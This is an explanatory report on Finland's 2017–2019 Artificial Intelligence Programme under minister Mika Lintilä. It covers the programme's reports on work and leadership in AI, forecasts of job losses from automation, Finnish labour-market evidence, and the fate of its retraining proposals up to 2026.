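# Mika Lintilä and the Finnish AI Programme's reports on work (2018) and on leading in AI (2019)

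## Lintilä's AI Programme and what he said about it

Mika Lintilä is a Finnish politician of the Centre Party who, as Minister of Economic Affairs, set up Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme (the AI Programme) on 18 May 2017. It was among the first national AI programmes in Europe and was meant to make Finland a leading country in applying artificial intelligence. Over two years it produced a strategy in October 2017, *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018 (the 2018 report), and a final report, *Leading the Way into the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019 (the 2019 report). Lintilä appointed the people who wrote these three reports but did not write any of them himself. His own articles, speeches and interviews about AI cover much less than the reports do.

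Lintilä became Minister of Economic Affairs in December 2016 in the government of Juha Sipilä, a Centre Party colleague and former technology entrepreneur, and held the post until that government left office on 6 June 2019. He was Minister of Finance under Antti Rinne for the next six months, then returned to Economic Affairs under Sanna Marin from December 2019 to June 2023. He was therefore the minister responsible for the AI Programme for almost its entire duration, and later for its successor.

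### Why the government wanted a programme

In *Suomen tekoälyohjelman 2017–2019 eettiset ulottuvuudet*, the public-administration scholar Siina Raskulla interprets the AI Programme as a product of Sipilä's wider economic policy. His government took office in 2015 with an agenda of entrepreneurship, employment and competitiveness, and it sought to raise productivity, particularly in the public sector, through digitalisation, experiments and lighter regulation.

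AI became part of that agenda at a seminar on 7 February 2017, to which Sipilä had invited politicians, executives and researchers. It was held at the House of the Estates in Helsinki. According to Aalto University's *Finland wants to be world’s number one in artificial intelligence*, he set out a vision of Finland as the world leader in AI. Lintilä sat on the panel with Risto Siilasmaa, the chairman of Nokia; Antti Rinne, who then led the opposition Social Democrats; and Samuel Kaski, an Aalto computer scientist. Kaski said the participants wanted a commitment reaching beyond one government's agenda.

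The programme's first report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), makes the economic case. It argues that the ability to use new technology accounts for up to two-thirds of economic growth, and cites a comparison of 11 developed countries in which Finland ranked second to the United States for how much growth AI could bring. The ranking comes from a study by the consultancies Accenture and Frontier Economics, which compared growth in a scenario with AI to a baseline without it. Because the ranking is a projection of potential, a country can do well on it before its companies use any AI. It was therefore a reason to start a programme, but not evidence that Finland was ahead. The report also lists limited resources and a small home market among Finland's weaknesses, which partly explains why the government chose to compete in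 using AI.

The 2018 Computer Weekly article *Finnish government backs national AI development strategy* describes Finland as looking for another company that could do what Nokia had done in mobile phones.

### How the programme worked

*Tekoälyajan työ*, the Finnish original of the 2018 report (Koski and Husso 2018), quotes in full the two aims stated in the decision of 18 May 2017. AI and robotics were to become a success factor for Finnish companies, and Finland was to be the best in the world at applying AI. This was narrower than Sipilä's ambition in February, which was leadership in AI as such. By October the ambition was also weaker, and the strategy's preface was about how Finland could become "one of the frontrunners" among the countries that apply AI. The two sentences of the decision gave no measure for being the best or among the best.

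A steering group ran the programme. Its chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia who by then chaired the packaging company Huhtamäki, and its deputy chair was Ilona Lundström, a director general at the ministry. The members, including Samuel Kaski, came from universities, industry and the public sector, according to Aalto University's *Academy Professor Samuel Kaski takes part in shaping Finland’s AI future*. The OECD says their mandate ran to the end of the government's term.

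The group summarised its assignment in four questions. How could the public and private sectors support companies that produce AI-based innovations? How could businesses benefit from reusing the public sector's data? How would AI affect individuals, work and society? What did all this require of the public sector? Only the third question concerns the effects on people and work, while the other three concern what companies need or what the state should do.

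Sub-groups did much of the preparation. There were three when the strategy came out, DG Trésor, the French Treasury, counted four in its account of the strategy, and by June 2018 there were five, including one on skills and innovation and one on data and the platform economy. More than 100 experts took part. Ala-Pietilä and Lundström called the arrangement a network of networks. Its advantage was that many of the people who would have to carry out the recommendations had helped to draft them, though the same people often had a stake in what the state would fund. Kalle Kantola of the state research centre VTT, a member of the steering group's support staff, told Computer Weekly that the aim was to move things along "rather than draft some long, boring report", though the final report came to 133 pages.

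The strategy of October 2017 grouped its measures under eight headings, the key actions:

1. Make companies more competitive through AI.
2. Use data in all sectors.
3. Speed up and simplify the adoption of AI.
4. Secure top-level expertise and attract experts from abroad.
5. Make bold decisions and investments.
6. Build the world's best public services.
7. Set up new models of cooperation.
8. Make Finland a trendsetter in the age of AI.

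None of the eight was about jobs or ethics. The steering group had added three more by 2019, on the changing nature of work, on steering AI in a trust-based and human-centred direction, and on security.

Raskulla objected to the programme's whole design, arguing that one ministry's remit should not have decided what Finland's future with AI looks like. Companies come first in the reports, and citizens appear mainly as workers, entrepreneurs and customers. The programme's motto was that AI is the new electricity, but Raskulla thought it looked more like the new Nokia. The government did cover data rules and ethics separately in *Eettistä tietopolitiikkaa tekoälyn aikakaudella* (2018), a Ministry of Finance report on information policy, but Raskulla found citizens in much the same economic roles there.

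### Who wrote the 2018 and 2019 reports

The strategy left five matters for later: the labour market and unemployment security, moving between jobs, ethics, the coordination of digitalisation, and overall security. Ala-Pietilä and Lundström called the effect on work and society the most significant open question and promised recommendations for August 2018. A sub-group led by Osmo Soininvaara, a Green politician and former minister, took on the task, finished early and published its report in Finnish on 20 June 2018.

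The group had met nine times. Its members were experts from the state administration, trade unions and universities, according to Kansan Uutiset, the newspaper of the Left Alliance. They did not represent those organisations, and the organisations did not commit themselves to the result. A recommendation needed majority support in the group, and Koski and Husso, who edited the report, warn that the conclusions do not necessarily reflect every member's view.

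The text has the same loose structure. Different combinations of members prepared the four main chapters (on growth and employment, the labour market, skills, and ethics), and each chapter stands on its own. Anu Järvensivu, Seija Ilmakunnas and Ville Kyrki prepared the one on growth and employment. The editors wanted the members' own views to come through, so they did not try to make the document uniform. The 2018 report is therefore best read as expert advice to the government that reflects several views.

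Proposals on social policy were outside the group's task. Soininvaara wrote in the opening chapter that responsibility for protecting the weakest should shift towards state-funded social policy, but the chapter goes no further than noting that work must pay and that there would be more need for wage subsidies or income top-ups.

The steering group and its secretariat wrote the 2019 report themselves, so they were reporting on the progress of a programme they ran. They added company cases and the views of an international panel of experts. Ala-Pietilä and Lundström signed the preface, and there is no foreword by Lintilä.

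The European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) dates the final report to June 2019. That matches the English edition, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), which is dated 12 June. Raskulla gives 14 March 2019 for the Finnish original. The government changed between the two dates. Sipilä's cabinet had resigned on 8 March, after its health and social care reform failed, but stayed on as a caretaker through the April election and the coalition talks that followed. Lintilä was therefore still Minister of Economic Affairs when the final report first appeared. By 12 June he had moved to Finance, and Katri Kulmuni, also of the Centre Party, had his old post.

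The English text kept a sentence that left the next stage to "the next Government", although that government had by then been in office for six days. Its prime minister was Rinne, who had sat on Sipilä's panel in 2017. It is not clear who presented the report in March, and no public comment on it by Lintilä is known, though he may well have made one. The caretaker government was in its last weeks and an election was a month away, which made it a poor time for a minister to draw attention to a technology programme.

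### What Lintilä himself said

When the programme began, Lintilä talked mostly about better services. According to Nordic Labour Journal's *Finland wants to teach the world more about AI*, he said AI would go through medical data in seconds, make diagnoses more accurate, and optimise shipping routes, energy use and maintenance. He pointed out that consumers already encountered AI whenever a digital service helped them find a hotel or a film. He wanted Finland to be one of the world leaders in AI and in "new ways of working", a phrase that did not specify what the work would be like for the people doing it.

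Lintilä came closest to that subject in *Artificial intelligence will enable a smarter and cleaner Europe*, a signed article for a European policy magazine in mid-2017. He cited estimates, without naming their source, that between 25% and 40% of existing tasks could already be automated, and added in brackets that he meant tasks, not jobs. A job is made up of many tasks, so an employee who hands a third of them to a machine may keep the job and use the time for other things. He also asked how AI would change the content and amount of work, what retraining people would need, and what would follow for welfare systems, but left the answers to the task force he had just set up.

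Lintilä was more definite about growth, citing the Accenture and Frontier Economics study's claim that AI could double the growth rate of many EU countries. He expected AI to save raw materials and energy in manufacturing and to affect services even more. He asked the EU for a common vision, forward-looking legislation and funding. He also said Europe should minimise AI's negative effects, but did not specify which ones he meant beyond the questions about work and welfare.

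By 2018 Lintilä's tone was more urgent. "We are not hiding our ambition here," he told Computer Weekly. He wanted Finland to lead in applying AI and robotics for the benefit of societies and enterprises, and he thought the sooner it started, the more it would gain. He said that within as little as five years, AI could change people's lives more than any other invention. He gave no figures to support this, and it seems slightly at odds with the modest examples of the year before.

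At the launch of the 2018 report, again in the House of the Estates, Kansan Uutiset quoted Lintilä as saying that jobs and skill requirements were certain to change, and that social and problem-solving skills were important. Two remarks in one newspaper are thin evidence of what he said at the event, but neither mentions the forecast that AI would destroy 15% of jobs or the proposal for training vouchers. The newspaper credited the forecast to the consultancy McKinsey and the proposal to the group's report, which considered heavy job losses in Finland unlikely. Soininvaara said that as many as a million Finns would need retraining, joked about raising the school-leaving age to 65, and asked whether a bank manager who decides on home loans arbitrarily is really better than a machine. In a separate Kansan Uutiset story, Antti Palola, who chaired the employee confederation STTK, welcomed the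 report's concrete proposals and called for investment in training.

Lintilä made two undated statements during the same government's term. At the FiCom Forum, an industry event in Helsinki, he predicted that China would soon overtake the United States in AI and called the Americans very arrogant about it. He also said, according to the electronics news site ETN, that no EU country had the resources to be at the front of AI development, so Finland had to apply the technology instead. This is the plainest reason he gave for the programme's goal, and it is more sober than the talk of world leadership around the programme.

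The other statement is a second signed article, Lintilä's *The Finnish initiative on AI startups*, which dates from 2018 or early 2019, judging by its figures. It is about venture capital, a new residence permit for foreign founders, and a state-owned development company that would invest in AI with money from state shareholdings. Lintilä also mentions retraining, but as part of what start-ups need, and only in passing as something owed to people whose work is changing. His example is a government-funded pilot through which the University of Helsinki had opened its first-year computer science courses to anyone interested, free and without an application.

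These two articles are better evidence of his priorities than the press quotations, since he chose what went into them. They don't mention ethics, privacy or discrimination. They also don't say who should pay for large-scale retraining, or what should happen to people who end up in worse-paid work, a prospect Soininvaara raised in the 2018 report. An economics minister writing for business-minded readers would naturally lead with growth. But the concerns about inequality and machine decisions that the programme is partly remembered for came from the groups Lintilä appointed, and he should not get credit or blame for their arguments.

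In November 2020, back at Economic Affairs, Lintilä launched a successor, the Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme, for the digitalisation of industry. Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelma* (2021) dates the launch to 13 November, while the ministry's *Toimintakertomus Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelma* (2023) gives 11 November. Lintilä appointed Jussi Herlin of the lift maker Kone as chair and asked the new steering group to assess where Finland stood in the "fourth industrial revolution" and to propose measures. The programme aimed for sustainable growth and employment through faster productivity growth in companies.

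Lintilä described the programme in a government release a year after its launch. NordenBladet reprinted the release as *How can Finland achieve the 2030 artificial intelligence vision?* He now wanted Finland's small and medium-sized companies to lead internationally in developing digitalisation, and he called the green and digital transitions the most important drivers of sustainable development and competitiveness. He didn't mention in the release the questions he had asked in 2017 about the amount of work, retraining and welfare systems.

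## Job forecasts and economic theory in the 2018 report

The 2018 report cited several forecasts of job losses, ranging from under 7% to 47%. One of them, which Kansan Uutiset took up at the launch, was that AI would destroy 15% of Finnish jobs. Osmo Soininvaara's working group compared the forecasts but did not choose one. It concluded that automation would probably eliminate few whole occupations but take over human work in many. The group based its advice to the state more on an economic model than on these forecasts.

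### Rating whole occupations

The group joined a debate that began with *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations. Frey and Osborne used job descriptions from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. With machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt sure about and marked each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, or 0 if it could not. They then scored every occupation on nine abilities that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They trained a statistical classifier on the marks and scores of the 70 occupations and used it to give all 702 a probability of computerisation. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk and accounted for 47% of US employment. Another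 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

Frey and Osborne checked the method by training the classifier on half of the marked occupations and having it predict the marks of the other half. It scored almost 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This showed that their judgements were consistent, but nobody could know whether they were correct until machines had taken over the work.

The Soininvaara group misreported Frey and Osborne's result, writing in Koski and Husso that as much as 47% of US employment will be automated within 20 years, with a probability of 70%. Frey and Osborne wrote that the occupations were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They estimated what was technically possible, not how many jobs companies would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance.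 The 70% is the minimum probability for an occupation to count as high risk, not the chance that the whole 47% will be automated.

Mika Pajarinen and Petri Rouvinen of Etla, a Finnish economic research institute, did the equivalent analysis for Finland in 2014 and found a third of employment at high risk.

### Rating tasks

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn reached a much lower figure in a 2016 OECD working paper. They used the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which people report what they do at work, and found that about 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable. The figure for Finland was under 7%. Nedelkoska and Quintini extended the analysis to 32 countries in 2018 and put 14% of jobs at high risk, with a probability of automation above 70%. About a third of jobs had a probability between 50% and 70%. In Finland, the two groups together made up about a third of jobs, and only Norway and New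 Zealand had a lower share.

Frey and Osborne also considered tasks, since they marked an occupation 1 only if a machine could do all of its tasks. But they applied one standard description to everyone with the same job title, whereas the survey showed that people with the same title do different things. Suppose a country has 1,000 bookkeepers, and the standard description, which is mostly routine entries, gives the occupation a 0.9 probability of automation. All 1,000 are then at high risk. If 800 of them also advise clients or train colleagues, a rating of their own tasks might give these 800 a probability of 0.6, which is medium risk. The share at high risk would then fall from 100% to 20% without any change in what machines can do.

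Task ratings can also understate the risk to jobs, because they treat each person's mix of tasks as fixed. An employer could instead give all the client work to 200 bookkeepers and dismiss the rest. According to Verde's *Tekoäly osaa jo suuren osan monen ammattilaisen työstä* (2026), VATT, the state's economic research institute, now focuses on whether AI can handle a whole chain of tasks on its own and whether demand for a service grows as it becomes cheaper.

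In its 2017 global report, the consultancy McKinsey rated work activities and found that existing technology could automate about half of them, but only about 5% of occupations completely. Its report on Finland went further and forecast actual job losses by 2030. Both the 15% figure and the figure of a million people to be retrained come from the report on Finland.

The forecasts' percentages are easier to compare as numbers of jobs. The group cites a Statistics Finland count of about 152,000 self-employed people in 2013, around 6% of everyone in work, which implies total employment of about 2.5 million. This estimate is precise enough for the comparison because the forecasts differ so widely.

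| Forecast | What it measures | Share | Finnish jobs out of 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Occupations at high risk, US | 47% | 1,175,000 if Finland had the US mix of jobs |
| Pajarinen and Rouvinen | Occupations at high risk, Finland | About a third | About 830,000 |
| Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn | Automatable jobs, rated by task, Finland | Under 7% | Under 175,000 |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Jobs at high risk, rated by task, 32 countries | 14% | 350,000 if Finland matched the average |
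| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Jobs at high or medium risk, rated by task, Finland | About a third | About 830,000 |
| McKinsey | Jobs lost by 2030, Finland | About 15% | About 375,000 |

The figure of 830,000 appears twice with different meanings. Pajarinen and Rouvinen counted only jobs at high risk of automation, while Nedelkoska and Quintini also counted jobs with a probability as low as 50%.

McKinsey's forecast loss of 375,000 jobs over the 12 years from 2018 comes to about 31,000 a year, or 1.25% of all jobs. Soininvaara pointed out that Finland had lost jobs considerably faster in earlier decades. The million people to be retrained are 40% of the workforce, so most of their jobs would change rather than disappear. Soininvaara also expected AI to affect Finland less than Germany. An unpublished working paper had classed about 9% of Finnish jobs in 2015 as repetitive and easy to automate,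 compared with about 30% in Germany.

### Acemoglu and Restrepo's model

The economist Mika Maliranta and four other members prepared the labour market chapter. They considered a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo the best tool available for studying automation. In the model, production consists of tasks that either people or machines can do, and automation moves tasks from people to machines.

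In a hypothetical industry, 1,000 people each make ten units and earn €100 a day, so a unit costs €10 and customers spend €100,000 a day. If software takes on 40% of the work, 600 people can make the same 10,000 units. The loss of the other 400 jobs is the displacement effect.

Lower prices bring some of the jobs back. If each unit takes €6 in wages and €2 in software, it costs €8. Customers who still spend €100,000 a day buy 12,500 units, which take 750 people to make. The 150 extra jobs are the productivity effect. It is weaker if people already have as much of the product as they want, a possibility the group mentions. If customers bought only 10,000 units, the industry would still employ 600 people, and customers would have €20,000 a day to spend on other things, which would create work elsewhere.

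Automation can also deepen, which means that machines get better or cheaper at tasks they already do. If the software's price falls to €1.50, a unit costs €7.50, customers buy about 13,300 units, and the industry employs 800 people. Nobody loses a task at this step, but the industry still has 200 fewer jobs than it started with, and only free software would bring them all back. The rest of the recovery has to come from new tasks that people do better than machines. In Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019), Acemoglu gives the example of the assembly line, which created work for machinists, engineers and financiers as well as line workers.

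The outcome depends heavily on how good the technology is. If the software cost €3.90 per unit instead of €2, the price would fall only to €9.90 and the industry would employ 606 people. Almost all of the displacement would remain, with hardly any gain in productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". In a later paper, they argued that recent technology had automated too much and created too few new tasks. They blamed this for stagnating demand for labour, rising inequality and slower productivity growth.

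Companies in a free market can automate too much because they count only their own costs. Suppose a machine costs €90 a day and replaces a worker who earns €100, saving the company €10. If the worker moves straight to another job that produces €100 of value, the country also gains €10. If the only work available produces €60, the country loses €30, because it has spent €90 on a machine to free €60 of labour. Distorted capital taxes and difficulty finding new jobs can widen this gap between the company's gain and the country's.

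The model's corrective forces are also slow. Maliranta and his co-authors cited nineteenth-century industrialisation as a sign that the adjustment could take a long time, with weak wage growth and higher inequality in the meantime.

Two chapters of the report disagree about why digital technology had not already raised productivity more. Järvensivu, Ilmakunnas and Kyrki thought that official statistics missed part of the benefit because they measure free services and quality improvements poorly. Maliranta's chapter rejects measurement problems as an explanation for the productivity slowdown. Both chapters nevertheless lead to the same remedy of complementary innovation, meaning new ways of working and organising that make people more valuable alongside AI.

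### Advice on innovation

The group concluded from the model that innovation policy should not try to speed up automation, because companies already have enough reason to replace labour when it is profitable. It argued that public money should go to research and development that creates new kinds of production and, through them, new tasks. The group wanted more support for organisational and social innovations, and a long-term workplace development programme linked to innovation policy. It also backed the goal of raising research and development spending to 4% of GDP by 2030, and wanted support to be awarded based on ambition and feasibility rather than company size.

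The group's advice fits awkwardly with the rest of the AI Programme. In the 2017 strategy, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment had called for joining a "race" to use AI, and one of the eight key actions was to speed up its adoption. Adopting AI is different from automating work. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can employ fewer radiologists or examine more patients with the same number. The key actions do not distinguish between adoption and automation, and a funding agency would find it hard to do so, because the effect depends on how a company uses the technology once it has it. The advice is compatible with spreading AI quickly only if somebody checks what the AI is used for.

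Finnish evidence also suggests that subsidising technology need not reduce employment. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, studied a subsidy programme that led manufacturing firms to invest much more in advanced technologies. Employment at these firms rose, and the mix of skills stayed the same. The study covers manufacturing rather than office work, and a subsidised firm may grow at its competitors' expense, so it does not establish what AI subsidies would do. But it weakens the case for assuming that faster investment in technology means fewer workers.

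The advice on complementary innovation found support among both unions and employers. In joint principles with the other central labour-market organisations, the trade union confederation SAK (2024) cites estimates that up to half of the benefits of AI and digitalisation come from changing how people work.

### Advice on the labour market

In the example of the €90 machine, whether the country gains or loses depends on where the displaced worker goes next, which helps explain why the group emphasized mobility. It wanted changing jobs to feel more attractive than staying. Public job-matching services should help people who already have jobs, for instance with an AI system that looks for suitable vacancies, and the state should restrict non-compete clauses. Soininvaara argued that when employed people move up, they leave less demanding jobs open to the unemployed and to newcomers. The state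 should not rescue companies that fail to adopt new technology, because productivity grows partly when workers leave such companies for better ones.

The same reasoning led the group to prefer social policy to rigid job protection. Rules that keep people in their present jobs do more harm when more of those jobs ought to change. But people still need just as much security, and may well need more. The group therefore proposed stronger social security and training to replace some of the protection that rigid rules provide. It thought the Nordic welfare state made Finland better prepared than the United States, but warned that benefits must not slow adjustment.

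This bargain is weak because workers lose job protection as soon as the rules change, while better benefits depend on later governments. In Demokraatti's *On aika lopettaa kaunistelu* (2026), Antti Alaja writes that Petteri Orpo's government has cut and tightened benefits to push people into work, although there isn't enough demand for their labour. If he is right, recent policy has gone against the part of the bargain meant to protect workers.

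The group also opposed a new legal class between employee and entrepreneur for people who find work through online platforms. It argued that a class with an employee's security and an entrepreneur's opportunities would distort competition, and that new boundaries would create more disputes and leave other people between the categories. The group cited temporary agency work as a precedent. Such work was sometimes unlawful in the early 1990s, but large agencies that wanted a respectable image gradually cleaned up the industry without a separate status for its workers. The comparison is limited because an agency accepts that it is an employer, whereas a platform may deny it while using an algorithm to set the terms of the work. The group acknowledged the algorithm's influence but thought updates to social security would be enough.

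### What Finnish data show

Finnish employment rose for years after the early forecasts. The employment rate of people aged 20 to 64 climbed from about 70% in the early 2010s to between 76% and 78% by 2025, according to the Statistics Finland survey data used in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026). In September 2026, however, Alaja put the employment rate about three percentage points below its 2022 peak and unemployment above 10%.

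Alaja blames Finland's employment problems on government cuts that have reduced consumption. This is a more plausible explanation than AI for problems so specific to Finland, because labour markets elsewhere in the EU have done well, as he also notes, and companies there can buy the same AI. Some of the problems do resemble what people fear from AI. In *Talous kasvaa mutta työllisyys ei kohene*, Kivinen (2026) described an economy that was growing without a recovery in employment, and in *Tahmeiden työmarkkinoiden tulokkaat*, Hautamäki (2026) described an exceptional rise in unemployment among people with higher education.

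A better test compares occupations in which AI can do much of the work with occupations in which it can do little. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2024) did this with Finland's income register in *The Effects of Generative AI Are Not Yet Visible*. In about the first 20 months after ChatGPT's release, earnings rose faster in the more exposed occupations, while employment trends did not differ between the two groups. The American think tank ITIF (2025) reports that the effect on pay was €78 a month.

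Their 2026 study repeats an American analysis in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to others. The Finnish data cover about 1.3 million private-sector employees a month, up to September 2025. Employment of people aged 26 to 30 fell slightly, but by about as much in the least exposed occupations as in the most exposed. When the two economists compared occupations within the same firms, they found that young people's employment had, if anything, risen in the more exposed ones. The share of employed Finns who used generative AI at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025.

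In *Tekoälymurros pikemminkin lisää kuin vähentää ihmistyötä*, Rouvinen (2026) still found no evidence in September 2026 that AI had affected Finnish pay or employment, though he expects the main change to come later. Twelve years earlier, he and Pajarinen had estimated that a third of Finnish employment was at risk. He now considers slow adoption a bigger danger for Finland than mass unemployment, a view closer to the programme's 2017 strategy than to the Soininvaara group's caution about automation. But he agrees with the group that the full benefits of AI require new ways of working.

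Frey and Osborne, like Nedelkoska and Quintini, expected automation to affect mainly people with low pay and little education. Soininvaara wrote that it would also take work from lawyers, doctors and bank managers. Kauhanen, Pajarinen and Rouvinen later found in *On the Impacts of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the labour-market elite was now relatively more exposed. In a companion paper, *Occupational Exposure to Text- and Code-Generating Artificial Intelligence in Finland* (2023), they estimated that 19% of employment was in occupations where generative AI could affect at least half of the tasks.

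Renault (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Finland's Labor Market*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, also arrives at 19%, but for the share of jobs that are highly exposed to AI and that AI is more likely to replace than to assist, such as those of software developers, finance professionals and secretaries. The share is 26% among people with higher education and 12% among the least educated. Soininvaara was therefore right to look beyond routine work, although Renault expects AI to help most people in health care and education. Soininvaara's expectation that Finland would get off lightly has less support, since the share is also about 19% in European countries outside the Nordic region. "Highly exposed" means more exposed than the median occupation, so the measure ranks jobs against each other and does not show how many will disappear.

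None of these data can confirm or refute the 2018 forecasts yet. McKinsey's 15% refers to jobs lost, while employment statistics also include jobs gained. If Finland lost 375,000 jobs by 2030 and created 400,000 others, the statistics would show a rise of 25,000. Testing the forecast would require counting the jobs lost and estimating how many would have been lost without AI. Frey and Osborne's figure is even harder to test, because it concerns what machines could do and has no firm deadline. The Etla comparisons would miss an effect that hit all occupations equally, and they deal with generative AI, while the older forecasts covered automation of every kind, including robots.

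The register data can show before 2030 whether employment in exposed occupations starts to fall behind employment in other occupations, and which age groups this affects first. In October 2026, according to Labore's *Mika Maliranta selvittämään tekoälyn vaikutuksia työelämään ja työmarkkinoihin* (2026), labour minister Matias Marttinen named Maliranta as one of the people who will assess AI's effects on Finnish work.

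## Proposals on retraining and ethics, and what became of them

To offer training in place of some job protection, Soininvaara's working group needed a way to fund and choose courses for perhaps a million people. The group proposed a skills account, a personal account or voucher that everyone of working age could spend on training. Finland has not introduced it, although in October 2026 the government approved a much smaller voucher with the same Finnish name, *osaamisseteli*.

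### How the skills account would work

Soininvaara wrote in Koski and Husso that each person would have an account for training money, which the state, employers and employees could pay into. People would use the money to buy courses from training providers. Entrepreneurs would have the same right to training as employees. The group suggested that the Employment Fund, due to be formed in 2019 by merging two older funds, could run the accounts and develop the training market. Employers and employees finance this fund through unemployment insurance contributions, so the group added that the accounts must also cover the unemployed and people outside working life.

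The group left the detailed rules to a later reform and did not specify an amount for the account. If the state, the employer and the employee each paid in €100 a year, a worker would have €3,000 after ten years, enough for a short course but not enough to replace a salary during a year of study.

Four members prepared the chapter on skills. Vesa Vuorenkoski came from Akava, a union confederation for highly educated employees, Penna Urrila from the employers' confederation EK, and the other two from the education and finance ministries. They argued that people often know their own skills best, while employers know best how the requirements are changing, so power and responsibility for training should be shared. Employers on their own would train too little, because each considers its own needs. A warehouse company gains when it teaches a forklift driver its own stock system, but if it pays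 for a general programming course, the driver may take the skill to a competitor. An account that belongs to the driver avoids this problem. It also means that providers earn money only from courses people choose, which is what the group meant by a demand-driven market.

The economics ministry (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö) later cited evidence for part of this diagnosis in *Ehdotus valtioneuvoston asetukseksi valtionavustuksesta työvoimaviranomaisille pitkäaikaistyöttömien osaamisen kehittämiseksi vuosina 2026-2028* (2026), a draft memo on the new voucher. The evidence came from a 2020 OECD review, which found that Finland had too few short courses relevant to work and steered adults towards full degrees even when they did not need one.

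But the same memo contains the best objection to the account. The Finns who most need training take part in it least, while those who take part most already have more education and better positions than average. A voucher makes a course cheaper, which does little for someone who doubts they can pass it or doesn't know which one to take. The group knew that many adults lacked the basic skills for further learning, and even asked whether Finland would one day have to discuss lifelong compulsory education. Yet it did not propose a larger account or personal guidance for these people.

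Living costs are another obstacle. The Future Competences Panel's *Continuous learning in Finland* (2018), a statement by experts appointed by the education ministry, describes how Mika Le Gall, a legal services assistant, became a coder at 44. He studied independently for four weeks and then took a 12-week course open only to people who had had no income for the previous three months. He doubted that he could have done it without the promise of a job at the end. A skills account could have paid for the course, but not for the months without a salary. The panel held that individuals should not bear sole responsibility for their skills.

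### The weaker version of 2019

In 2018 the working group wrote that an account or voucher would be created for everyone of working age. In *Leading the Way into the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the steering group of Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme recommended only that Finland "explore the opportunity" of granting one, and attributed this cautious version to the working group. The change is smaller than it looks, since the summary of the 2018 report had already described the account as a proposal for further preparation. The steering group wanted to consult interest groups and introduce the reform in phases, so that researchers could measure its effects. This was reasonable for a scheme with no cost estimate, but the steering group named no one to carry out the study and set no deadline.

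Under key action 9, on the changing nature of work, employees would get an individual right to a paid week of study, on average once a year, with the employer covering the salary. A week is about 2% of a year's pay, or roughly €800 for someone who earns €3,500 a month. Views differed on whether the employer or the state should pay for the course. The steering group cared more about who chose the content, because an employer is unlikely to choose the course that would help most if the employee lost the job. Training would lead to small qualifications, which the steering group compared to driving licences, so that what a person had learned would be visible to employers and job-matching software.

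Key action 9 also deals with skills that lose their market value because AI makes some work easier, a problem that training cannot solve. In the same way, taxi drivers who had memorised a city lost an advantage once anyone with a navigation device could find the way. Easier work does open jobs to people without special skills, and the steering group wanted more such jobs, supported by lower taxes on low-paid work or wage subsidies like Sweden's.

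### Compulsory education

The 2018 group wanted everyone to obtain at least an upper secondary qualification, either general or vocational. It proposed adding places and extending compulsory education to this level. It reasoned that people with little education are most likely to lose their jobs when the economy changes, and that a broad education makes it easier to learn a new occupation later. In 2019 the steering group still thought nobody should have to rely on basic education alone, but key action 9 contains no proposal to make further schooling compulsory.

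Parliament later extended compulsory education, which since August 2021 has continued until a young person turns 18 or completes an upper secondary qualification. The group noted that politicians were already debating the idea when it met, so the 2018 report does not deserve credit for the change. The law falls short of the group's aim, since a student can leave at 18 without a qualification. It does nothing for the million adults whose skills the group wanted to update.

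### What adults got instead

Sanna Marin's government reformed continuous learning for adults and, as part of this, set up the Service Centre for Continuous Learning and Employment in 2021 to fund training for people of working age. Officials decided which courses to fund, whereas under the account students would have chosen for themselves. The Soininvaara group and the Future Competences Panel had both called for such a reform in 2018, and Anita Lehikoinen of the education ministry sat on both. A 2022 study of the Finnish training market, cited by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, found that recent reforms had not increased the supply of continuous learning enough.

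Finland already had an adult education allowance, which the Employment Fund paid to help with living costs when people took time off work to study. Petteri Orpo's government abolished the allowance in 2024, so the fund, which the group had wanted to run the skills accounts, lost its main benefit for students. *Oppositio höykytti hallitusta aikuiskoulutustuen lakkauttamisesta* (Pohjolainen, 2026) reports that the opposition was still attacking the decision in September 2026. Niina Malm, a Social Democrat, asked whether the government was preventing exactly the retraining and career changes that the labour market needed.

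If further training goes mostly to people who are already well educated, an allowance for those with a job to take leave from may widen the gap. This is a better reason to direct the money to people with little education than to end the allowance, because they are the least likely to have savings to live on while they study.

The new skills voucher is for people aged 25 and over who have been unemployed for at least 12 of the past 14 months. The government approved it on 22 October 2026 and planned to have it in use by the end of the year, according to Demokraatti's *Osaamisseteli läpäisi seulan* (2026). The state gives a grant to municipal employment authorities, which agree on a service with the jobseeker and pay for it, so the jobseeker receives no money to spend, despite the voucher's name. The service can be career guidance, coaching or a short course, such as one leading to a licence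 required for a particular occupation. Participants keep any unemployment benefit they are entitled to, but normally still have to apply for four jobs a month.

A separate study voucher, which the education ministry launched as a trial in August 2026, works more like the proposed account. It pays for up to 30 credits of open higher education courses, about half a year of full-time study, and the holder chooses the courses. But according to Kaleva's *Uudenlainen opintoseteli käyttöön tänään* (2026), it is open only to people who have recently finished upper secondary school, were under 29 when they did so, and applied for higher education in the spring without taking up a place.

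| | Skills account (2018 proposal) | Skills voucher (2026) | Study voucher (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
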